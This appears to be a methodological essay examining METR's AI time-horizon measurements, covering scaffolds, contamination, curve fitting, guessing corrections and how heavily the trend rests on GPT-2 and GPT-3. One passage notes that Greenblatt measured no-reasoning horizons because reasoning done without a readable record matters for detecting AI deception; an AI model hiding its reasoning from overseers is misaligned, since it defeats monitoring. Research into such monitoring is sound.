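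The line between prompting an old model and making a new one is also unclear. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, can greatly change its behaviour at low cost. Two of the seven RE-Bench tasks involve improving old models. In one, a person or AI agent has to fine-tune the smallest GPT-2 into a useful chatbot. In the other, they have to use prompts and a scaffold to get GPT-3.5 to solve as many programming-contest problems as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 now succeeds at both in every attempt, so evaluators could use newer models to do much of the work of raising old models' scores. But a GPT-2 fine-tuned into a chatbot is arguably no longer the model released in 2019.

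### How much later methods have added

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the broadest early attempt to measure such gains. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute a model would have needed to reach the same score without the new method. If an improved model matches an ordinary one trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

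Their estimates were large. Most of the methods they examined had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | Over 5 times as much |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | About 10 times as much |
| An agent scaffold with memory and sub-tasks | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times as much |
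| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | No change |

Kwa and colleagues note that the computing power behind leading models has doubled every 6 to 10 months. At that rate, a ninefold gain in computing power takes 19 to 32 months. By this measure, on tasks where chain of thought helps, it makes a 2020 model perform like one trained about two years later.

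Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They relied on the papers that introduced each method, whose authors had an incentive to choose tasks that suited it, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. They also note that many methods work only in large models and that chain of thought usually helps bigger models more. Today's methods would therefore raise the early scores unevenly, changing GPT-2's little and those of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 more. None of the gains was measured on two-second questions like those in SWAA, where there may be little to reason about.

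More recent tests of scaffolds have found much smaller differences. Most of METR's measurements use either ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result, or Triframe, in which the model proposes several actions and rates them before the software carries out the best one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these general scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding tools, which many people suspect get more out of the models because the companies have put a lot of work into them. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, which is a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5.

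The transcripts suggest why. Developers built these tools to work with a person who checks in, and METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report and an offer to do more if the user wanted. In a task that limited how many times the model could query a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the answers. Codex also seemed to do worse than METR's own scaffold with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that OpenAI built for coding. METR estimated a time horizon of under an hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in the main test, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical.

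These results are good evidence that METR's choice of scaffold does not badly understate what recent models can do. They are weaker evidence about the effect of later methods, because METR ran these tests within months of each model's release. To measure that effect, someone would have to keep GPT-5 available and test it again in 2028.

### Time horizons without chain of thought

Developers have since built chain of thought into models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains that o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, did much better at mathematics and science than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, without much more computing power in training. Evaluators can ask GPT-3 to reason step by step, but giving it that training would turn it into a different model. They can still test every generation under the same conditions by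 making all the models answer without reasoning first.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, took this approach with easy mathematics problems. The models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning, and Greenblatt calculated their 50% time horizons by METR's method. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every nine months. Greenblatt wanted to track how much models can work out without leaving a readable record, which matters for detecting deception. Preventing written reasoning also removes one major difference between old and new models.

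The trend is slower than METR's seven-month doubling, as one would expect if written reasoning accounts for part of the progress on METR's chart. The comparison can't confirm this, though, because one series covers mathematics and the other software. Greenblatt also had no timed human attempts, so Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Greenblatt thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable. Errors in them would change the slope only if the errors varied with problem difficulty.

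A cleaner test would run the same models on the same timed problems both with and without written reasoning. The difference between the two slopes would show how much of the trend comes from written reasoning.

### Unequal effort

METR spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working through repeated rounds of development. Nearly all the models in the 2025 paper ran on Modular, a simple loop much like ReAct. Kwa and colleagues switched to Triframe for o1 and to a related scaffold for o1-preview because both models seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to the results.

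The extra work itself has little effect on the trend. If it doubled the horizons of both o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it shortened the doubling time by about 3% over the full record and about 5% since 2023.

The lack of extra help for GPT-4 could matter more. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that the model kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of them. Only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1 had this problem. A scaffold that compares several possible actions might have broken some of these loops, but METR ran every version of GPT-4 with the Modular scaffold. If a better scaffold had doubled the time horizons of the two 2023 versions, the doubling time since 2023 would rise from 172 days to roughly 230. The trend since 2019 would hardly change, because GPT-4 falls near the middle of that record.

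METR's present routine may widen the gap. METR explains on its live chart's page that it chooses a scaffold for each new model and makes any adjustments needed to prevent spurious failures. Early results suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so choosing the scaffold for each model tends to raise the time horizons of recent models. METR did not choose GPT-4's scaffold this way. The practice is reasonable for finding out what a new model can do, but it makes the trend line slightly steeper for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities.

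Larger token budgets appear to matter less, though they may also favor new models. A reader of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* asked whether the models improved because they could use up to 16 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues found that most models stopped improving long before they reached their limits. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million tokens, the most METR had ever allowed, but gained only modestly after the first 5 million. When METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, its time horizon barely changed.

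### The move from Vivaria to Inspect

In January 2026 METR moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran five models on the original TH1 tasks in both systems to see whether the move affected scores.

| Model | Horizon under Vivaria | Horizon under Inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
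| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

In METR's task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria, while the differences for the other three models could be due to chance. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. It looked closely at the tasks with the largest differences and found no pattern.

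The horizon of GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, was about a third shorter in the newer software, so modern tools do not always raise old models' scores. The change in software also altered the trend. Over the 560 days from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days under Vivaria and every 102 days under Inspect.

The effect may be smaller than that. METR also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the enlarged suite under both systems, and none of their horizons changed by more than a few minutes. GPT-4o's went from 6 minutes to 5. The move between systems can't explain why the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 35% in TH1.1, because METR ran that version under Vivaria both times. It may explain part of the 57% fall for the November 2023 version.

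### Contamination

A model may score higher than its ability warrants if it saw a test task or its solution in training, a problem called contamination. An old model can't have trained on a task written after its release, but a new model may have. Contamination can therefore raise recent scores without raising early ones, which makes the trend line too steep. Old models may have seen the older public problems that METR adapted for some of its tasks, but this hardly matters here because GPT-2 and GPT-3 score zero on all the longer tasks.

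The short tasks are fairly safe from training contamination. METR has made only one of the 66 SWAA questions public, and recent models answer nearly all 66 correctly anyway. The longer tasks in TH1.1 include 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. METR counts 28 of the HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks as public, although the public versions come with a request not to train on them.

When METR left these tasks out, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%. No other model's horizon fell sharply.

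| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best design for a larger model | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled components | 50% | 100% |
| Work out a hidden formula (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |

The first four are RE-Bench tasks rated at eight hours each, so success on them lengthens a model's horizon considerably. One would expect a jump like this if a developer had trained on the tasks, but Anthropic says it did not. METR adds that all the RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and that Opus 4.6 also does very well at such work in other tests. This makes real skill the more plausible explanation, though Anthropic's statement is the only direct evidence that it did not train on the tasks.

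The choice of tasks affects the slope of the trend. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in TH1.1. From that model to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 138 days if the public tasks count for both models, or about every 152 days if they count only for GPT-4. Excluding the public tasks has a broader effect on 80% horizons, the task length at which a model should succeed four times out of five. Many recent models have somewhat shorter 80% horizons without them.

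Removing the public tasks can't reveal whether a model was trained on similar material, a possibility that worried the critic who counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. A developer could write practice problems from the published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, or pay a data company to supply them, without seeing a private task. Many tasks in this range are security puzzles or exercises in training machine learning models, and OpenAI has openly worked to improve its Codex models at both. Because the range has so few tasks, one or two extra successes can noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon.

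Developers have commercial reasons to train on these topics, and the critic doesn't accuse any company of doing so to look good on METR's chart. A model that has practised security puzzles may really be better at them. Its score would then be accurate for security puzzles but would overstate how well it handles other work of the same length.

Training choices can also lower a horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but at none of those between two and four hours, which lowered its horizon to 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them security contests. The critic guesses that Anthropic had limited security training because of the danger of misuse. METR could test whether training on particular topics affects horizons by writing private tasks of the same lengths on topics missing from the published list. If recent models'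 horizons fell on the new tasks but those of the 2023 models didn't, practice on familiar topics would be a likely cause.

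## Estimating the time horizon of a very weak model

GPT-2 answered 40% of the SWAA questions correctly, and METR converts that score into a time horizon of about 2 seconds using a curve that relates a task's length to a model's chance of completing it. METR fits the curve the same way for every model, but the underlying data differ. o3's curve is based on about a hundred tasks of a minute or more, while GPT-2's is based on 66 short questions and the scores of zero that METR entered without testing the model.

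### The curve and its two numbers

Kwa and colleagues write the chance p that a model completes a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply the model's success rate drops as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, log h and log t cancel and the chance of success is σ(0) = 0.5, which is why h is the 50% horizon. For a given β, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of h to t, so a model with a 2-second horizon has the same chance on a 4-second task as a model with a 2-hour horizon has on a 4-hour task.

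For t, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful human times, which gives slow outliers less influence than an ordinary average. According to METR's list of the method's limitations, an ordinary average would make the task times about 25% longer. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and counts every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task gives a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

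If S is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, METR chooses the h and β that maximise the sum, over all tasks, of

w · [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

These values make the observed results most likely. The weight w is 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the same family. A task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task that is alone in its family, and the whole family counts as much as four such tasks. SWAA's five families contain 39% of the tasks in the 2025 suite but get only about a fifth of the weight, if the families within each set are roughly equal in size.

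METR calculates error bars with a bootstrap, refitting the curve to 10,000 random resamples of its data. Each resample draws task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, METR gives a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original suite, with a range of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. The range reflects chance in which tasks the suite contains, but not errors that affect every task of a certain kind, such as correct guesses.

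Repeated attempts at a task also give less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, METR's curves would imply that a model always succeeds or always fails on about 60% of tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found that the figure is 83%. Eight attempts by GPT-2 at one question therefore give little more information than one, and its score is roughly as precise as one based on 66 independent observations, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

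### The 80% horizon

The same curve gives the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. Success is then four times as likely as failure, and σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is log 4. So β(log h − log t) = log 4, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a seventh if β is 0.7. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

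METR also found that 80% horizons double every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days for 50% horizons. This is weaker support for the trend than it seems, because each model's two horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. If every model had the same slope β, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two doubling times would match. METR acknowledges that the horizons are not fully independent. A model that gets better at tasks it rarely completes can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the improvement makes the fitted curve less steep.

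### Difficulty from human times or from model scores

METR adapted its formula from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for exams in which the difficulty of a question and the ability of a student both have to come from the answers. The usual two-parameter version is

p = σ((ability − difficulty) · β)

with a separate β for each question. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. A question is hard if few students answer it correctly, especially if the strong ones fail it too.

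Kwa and colleagues replaced the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete the task, and gave each model, rather than each task, its own β. This expresses ability as a length of time and lets METR fit each model separately. GPT-2's horizon therefore does not change when METR tests a new model, whereas in item response theory each new set of scores can shift every difficulty estimate and therefore every ability estimate.

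In exchange, METR loses a check on the human times. If people took 3 seconds on a question that every model easily gets right, item response theory would rate it as easy, but METR's formula would still treat it as a 3-second task. Item response theory would not help much with GPT-2, though, because newer models get nearly all of SWAA right, so their scores provide almost no information about which of the short questions are harder. The estimated difficulties would depend mostly on the scores of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the same models that the difficulties were meant to help measure.

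In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) refitted METR's data with a Bayesian version of item response theory and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The 80% horizon is easier to dispute in this way than the 50% horizon because it depends on β as well as h.

### From three scores to three horizons

*AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data, lists horizons of 2.4 seconds for GPT-2, 8.9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36.3 seconds for GPT-3.5.

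A simplified example shows how much each horizon owes to the short questions. Suppose that every SWAA question took people exactly 4 seconds, and ignore the longer tasks. A model with success rate s then has the horizon

h = 4 seconds · (s / (1 − s))^(1/β)

The table gives the result for three values of β, using natural logarithms throughout. The "corrected" rows remove lucky guesses.

| Model and SWAA score | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
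| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 40% | 1.8 s | 2.2 s | 2.7 s |
| GPT-2, corrected to 20% | 0.25 s | 0.55 s | 1.0 s |
| GPT-3, 65% | 14 s | 9.7 s | 7.4 s |
| GPT-3, corrected to 53% | 5.2 s | 4.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-3.5, 95% | 24 min | 4.5 min | 76 s |
| GPT-3.5, corrected to 93% | 13 min | 2.9 min | 56 s |

With β at 0.7, the example gives horizons close to METR's figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2's horizon hardly depends on β, because its score is close to 50% and so the curve crosses 50% near the length of the tasks it attempted. The horizon depends more on which questions happened to be chosen. Moving GPT-2's score down or up by one standard error, to 34% or 46%, changes its horizon to about 1.6 or 3.2 seconds.

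GPT-3.5's horizon lies in the gap between SWAA and HCAST. A score of 95% on 4-second questions is compatible with a horizon of one minute or 24 minutes, so the estimate of 36 seconds must come mainly from the model's failures on HCAST. If every HCAST task took half an hour, a curve through 95% at 4 seconds and the HCAST score of 1% at half an hour would cross 50% at 43 seconds. With an HCAST score of 3%, it would cross at 66 seconds. Two more successes per hundred attempts would lengthen the horizon by half, and GPT-3.5 might have gained that many from a scaffold better suited to it.

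### Correct answers by guesswork

Lucky guesses on SWAA's multiple-choice questions also raise the scores of weak models. METR's formula has no floor to allow for this, and it predicts a success rate close to zero when a task is much longer than the model's horizon. Item response theory has a standard remedy, which is to add the chance of guessing correctly, γ:

p = γ + (1 − γ) · σ(β(log h − log t))

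Suppose that all the questions had four options and that GPT-2 knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest. Its score of 40% would equal k + 0.25(1 − k), so k would be 20% and half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. In the example with 4-second questions and a β of 0.7, correcting for guessing halves the horizon twice, from about 2.2 seconds to 0.55. The corrected figure is shorter than any task in SWAA, so it would be an extrapolation.

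Correcting for guessing lowers the horizon less as models improve, because a model that knows most of the answers guesses less often. The correction cuts GPT-3's horizon by half. With the HCAST failures included, it cuts GPT-3.5's by about a seventh, from 43 seconds to 37. Ignoring guessing therefore overstates GPT-2's horizon the most and makes the early part of the trend too flat.

Kwa and colleagues reply in a footnote that only some SWAA tasks are multiple choice, that leaving out the guessing term affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that it does not meaningfully change their results. The correction is indeed considerably smaller than it would be if every task were multiple choice. If multiple-choice questions carry three fifths of SWAA's weight, and GPT-2 knows the same share of answers in every family, then it knows 29% of the answers and its horizon falls to about 1.1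 seconds. The drop would be smaller still if GPT-2 sometimes gave an answer that was not one of the options.

On these figures, the reply is a reasonable defence of the long trend, because halving GPT-2's horizon is a small change compared with the nearly twelve doublings between GPT-2 and o3. GPT-2's horizon itself is less certain, since it could be 1 second or 2 depending on a term that METR left out. METR's data are public, so anyone can add the term for the multiple-choice questions alone and see how far the three early horizons move.

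### The regularization error

Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that was not in the formula METR had described. METR's note on modelling assumptions explains that the software subtracted β² from the quantity it was maximising, and gave the data ten times the weight of this penalty. This technique, called regularization, is used to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it pushed every β towards zero and made all the curves too shallow.

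A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length for a strong model, which succeeds at most of its tasks, and at a shorter length for a weak model, which fails at most of its tasks. The error therefore lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, which made the trend too steep.

The changes also differ in size. If β fell from 0.7 to 0.6 in the 4-second example, GPT-2's horizon would drop by 9%. The horizon of a model that succeeded at 80% of one-hour tasks would rise by about 40%, from 7.2 hours to 10.1, because its curve has further to go before it reaches 50%. METR's real correction was smaller, at most 20% for recent models.

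The 2025 paper tested its trend with different amounts of regularization and found little effect. That was probably correct for the models of the time, whose time horizons were well within the range of task lengths in the suite. It was no longer true once the best models could complete most of the tasks.

### Other curves

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. With a β of 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon should fail a 15-second task only once in about 2,900 attempts. Real models fail more often, which is why Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell when METR removed the model's failures on easy tasks. Removing them also almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

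The note on modelling assumptions compares many alternatives to METR's method. One caps every success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. Others reduce the influence of extreme results, or replace the formula with average success rates on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most give recent models 50% horizons up to 35% shorter than METR's method does. Estimates generally change less for models further from the edge of the suite.

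METR tested how well each method predicted held-out results by leaving out one task family at a time. A logistic curve with a single β shared by all the models predicted best. This suggests that METR's tasks aren't enough to estimate a separate β reliably for each model. A shared β is attractive for the three oldest models, which have so few informative results, but their horizons would then depend on how newer models' success rates decline over tasks of minutes and hours. According to the 4-second example, this would matter little for GPT-2.

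Partial credit also affects the oldest and newest models differently. If METR counted it instead of using a pass mark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would rise from about one hour to nearly two. Kwa and colleagues think this would overstate recent models' abilities, since an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than human-level performance half the time. They add that it would probably exaggerate the slope of the trend, because longer tasks are more likely to have graded scores. GPT-2's horizon would not change, because all the SWAA questions are marked either right or wrong.

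### Noise in the task lengths

METR's formula treats each task length as exact, although most are estimates or come from only a few human attempts. Random errors in the lengths weaken the relation between length and success, which makes the fitted curve shallower. This again lengthens the estimated horizons of the strongest models.

To estimate the effect, METR used SIMEX, a technique that adds noise to data to work out what removing the existing noise would do. METR made 200 copies of its data at each of several levels of extra noise, refitted the curve to every copy and recorded how the horizon changed. It then extrapolated that pattern back to zero noise. The result suggests that the leading models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer.

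METR assumed that the SWAA times contained no noise, because its employees timed those tasks by a different method and the tasks have essentially no effect on the horizons of recent models. GPT-2's horizon depends entirely on them, so METR's noise analysis gives little information about the start of the trend. Random errors in 66 short timings should mostly cancel out, but an error shared by all of them would carry over to the estimate. If METR's employees were all 20% too slow, for example, GPT-2's estimated horizon would be 20% too long.

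ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also counted people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out when it calculates task lengths. Including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, or roughly half a doubling. People rarely failed the short SWAA tasks, so this adjustment should increase the estimated lengths of longer tasks much more than those of short ones. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals on the horizons 14% wider.

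### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All these calculations assume that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Over the whole suite this looks roughly right. Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate falls by about 7 percentage points per doubling, and that task length accounts for about 80% of the variation. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption more closely on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI models. They replaced log t in METR's formula with a flexible function of it:

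log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log t)

Here α is the model's ability, and all the models share the same β and f. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that can bend to fit the data but never falls. In a fuller version of the analysis, each task's difficulty can differ from what its length predicts, and tasks in the same family tend to differ in the same direction. This version restores the part of item response theory that METR had dropped, because it uses the models' scores to help determine how hard each task is.

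The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

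To check that the bend wasn't just an artifact of a flexible curve, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both of their versions beat the shared-β logistic curve, the best performer in METR's own comparison, on all 12 of the measures they used to score the predictions. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes from the pooled results.

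The curve may be shallow because the tasks switch from single questions to agent work at about one minute. If much of the difficulty of a 3-minute task lies in working as an agent at all, a 20-minute task need not be much harder. The time people spend reading instructions is a less likely cause, because a fixed delay gives tasks of very different real lengths similar measured times, which should make the curve steeper there.

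The flat stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, covers 3.9 doublings, a third of the 11.7 in the long trend from GPT-2 to o3. Nearly every model in the 2025 paper from GPT-4 to the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which METR put at 29 minutes, has a horizon in this range. Small differences in ability can produce large differences in horizon here, which may partly explain why the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell so far in TH1.1.

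The three oldest models fall below the flat stretch, in a range where equal ratios of time are closer to equal steps in difficulty. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is harder to interpret. The horizon rises from 36 seconds to 5.4 minutes, just over three doublings in a year, and crosses both the gap in the tasks and the start of the flat stretch. A spline can't fill that gap any better than a logistic curve, because there are too few results in it to determine where the curve should bend.

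If ability rose steadily, true time horizons on METR's chart would rise steadily through the seconds, quickly from 2 minutes to 30, and then more slowly, rather than in a straight line. METR's published horizons show no such pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that the published horizons match the models' estimated abilities almost perfectly once both are on the same scale (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they match the new time horizons. A model's ability depends on its results across the whole suite, so one stretch where difficulty is flat has little influence on it, and METR's straight-line assumption converts that ability directly into a time horizon.

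The line from seconds to hours is therefore better evidence of steady growth in ability on these tasks than of the exact length of task that a given model can do. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but extending the line to month-long tasks also requires difficulty to keep rising with length at the same rate, and they see no reason to assume that it will beyond today's 30-hour limit. Horizons would grow quickly with little gain in ability if difficulty levelled off again, and slowly despite continued improvement in models if it rose steeply.

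## Fitting the trend and testing how far it rests on the oldest models

METR gets its doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's time horizon against the model's release date. Three of the 12 models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, came out so much earlier than the rest that they provide most of the information about the slope.

### The regression

The line is

log₂(horizon) = a + b · (release date)

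Kwa and colleagues fit the line by ordinary least squares, choosing a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to it. With dates in days, b is the number of doublings per day and the doubling time is 1/b. For the 12 frontier models released between 2019 and April 2025, b is about 0.0048, or one doubling every 207 days.

The 95% confidence interval, from 166 to 240 days, comes from refitting the line to each of METR's bootstrap resamples. It accounts for chance in which tasks the suite contains, but not in which models METR tested. It also doesn't account for errors in the human times, in the zeros entered for GPT-2 or in the substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models and these values are the same in every resample.

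The line explains at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms (R² ≥ 0.96). However, R² compares the scatter around the line with the total range, and almost any scatter looks small against a range of more than eleven doublings. A typical model is about half a doubling from the line, while GPT-3.5 is a full doubling below it and o3 is a full doubling above.

Kwa and colleagues tried many variations of the analysis, such as plotting models by estimated training date instead of release date, leaving out RE-Bench, and rating each task by the time its fastest or slowest successful person took. The trend held up in nearly all of them, but none replaced the short tasks or the three models that depend on them.

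### How far one model can tilt the line

If one model's point moves up by δ doublings, the slope changes by

Δb = δ(x − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is that model's release date, x̄ is the average release date and the sum covers all the models. Moving a point near the average date shifts the whole line up or down with little tilt, while moving a distant point tilts it. Statisticians call this pull leverage.

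The average release date of the 12 models is July 2023. GPT-2 came out about 1,614 days earlier and o3 only 639 days later. Because the formula squares each model's distance from that average, GPT-2 makes up 45% of the sum, GPT-3 23%, GPT-3.5 4%, and the other nine models together 28%.

The simplest fit uses only two points, GPT-2 and o3, which are 11.7 doublings and about 2,253 days apart. Multiplying GPT-2's horizon by four removes two doublings from that gap, and dividing it by four adds two. The table compares the effect on this fit with the effect on a fit to all 12 models.

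| GPT-2's horizon | Days per doubling, GPT-2 and o3 only | Days per doubling, all 12 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four times shorter | 165 | 186 |
| As published | 193 | 207 |
| Four times longer | 232 | 234 |

An error in GPT-2's horizon changes the slope of the full fit only about 63% as much as it would change the slope of a line through two points. The full fit also includes the other 11 models, so the line doesn't have to pass through GPT-2's point.

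This supports the claim in METR's list of limitations that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or 3 seconds. The doubling time would be about 183 days with a half-second horizon and 211 days with a 3-second one. If nothing else changed, GPT-2's horizon would have to be longer than about 13 seconds or shorter than about an eighth of a second to move the doubling time outside METR's confidence interval. Removing lucky guesses, which roughly halves the horizon, shortens the doubling time by only about 11 days.

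An error that affects all three old models changes the trend more than the same error in one of them. If the mix of short tasks halved their measured horizons, correcting it would raise the doubling time to about 234 days, the same as quadrupling GPT-2's horizon alone. METR's argument that shared errors cancel out of the slope doesn't apply here, because the short tasks have almost no effect on the horizons of recent models.

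The three retrospective points make progress look slower. Leaving out GPT-2 cuts the doubling time from 207 days to about 195, and leaving out all three cuts it to roughly 185. Without the three, however, the slope is about three and a half times as uncertain for the same amount of scatter, because the sum of squared distances of the release dates from their mean is only a twelfth as large for the nine remaining models.

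### Extending the recent trend backwards

METR ran a stricter version of this test by dropping the short tasks as well as the old models. Kwa and colleagues measured the models released from 2023 onwards on HCAST and RE-Bench alone, which gave a doubling time of 172 days, and extended that line back to 2019. If the line starts from the middle of the recent points, it reaches these horizons at the older release dates:

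| Model | Horizon implied by the recent trend | Horizon METR measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 43 seconds | 36 seconds |
| GPT-3 | about 3 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-2 | about half a second | 2.4 seconds |

These matches are close, given that the line is extrapolated back four years from its earliest data. They are also evidence for the long trend, because the two sets of tasks have nothing in common. If SWAA had overstated or understated the old models' abilities by a factor of hundreds, the mismatch would be obvious.

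But the test could not have detected a moderate error. The nine recent models cover just two years, and their scatter is compatible with doubling times from roughly 130 to 255 days. Extrapolating at those rates puts GPT-2's horizon anywhere from a few hundredths of a second to about 6 seconds. That range is more than a hundredfold, so agreement was likely even if SWAA was off by a factor of three or four.

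The reported agreement has also weakened. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 2023–2025 growth rate matched the long-run rate to within 11%, while the later version describes recent growth as about 20% faster. Adding o3 probably explains most of the change. In a fit to METR's published horizons, leaving out o3 raises the long-run doubling time by only about 5 days, to 212, but the doubling time since 2023 by about 25 days, to 210, so the two trends then have almost the same slope. A short series is very sensitive to its newest point, much as the long one is to GPT-2.

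Thomas Kwa, the lead author, argues that dropping the short tasks removes most of the study's statistical power. His example is a rerun with only the 32 fully private tasks. Using 32 tasks instead of 170 widens the error bars by a factor of about 2.3. None of the 32 is easy enough for models older than GPT-4, so the series also shrinks to a third of its length. This makes the slope a further three times as uncertain, for error bars about seven times as wide overall. With the private tasks alone, some of METR's resamples produced horizons with the wrong sign on the slope, and an extrapolation from 2024–2025 put the arrival of month-long tasks between early 2026 and mid-2047 (an 80% interval).

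Kwa is right that the short tasks make the estimate more precise, but they may also introduce a systematic error, which METR's confidence interval doesn't measure. Kwa thinks another benchmark is unlikely to give GPT-2 and GPT-3 horizons ten times longer or shorter. A tenfold error in both would change the doubling time to about 155 or 305 days, well outside the interval, while a threefold error would change it to about 180 or 245 days, inside it. METR therefore needs its short tasks to be right to within a factor of about three, which is stricter than Kwa's condition but still modest.

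### The January 2026 revision

When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, it changed the longer tasks, which tested the trend differently. It recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. The horizons of the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose by 7%, o3's by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%, so the recent trend became steeper.

| Period | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
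| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, partly from TH1 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The TH1 figure for the whole period is 196 days, not 207, because by January 2026 METR had added the models released during 2025.

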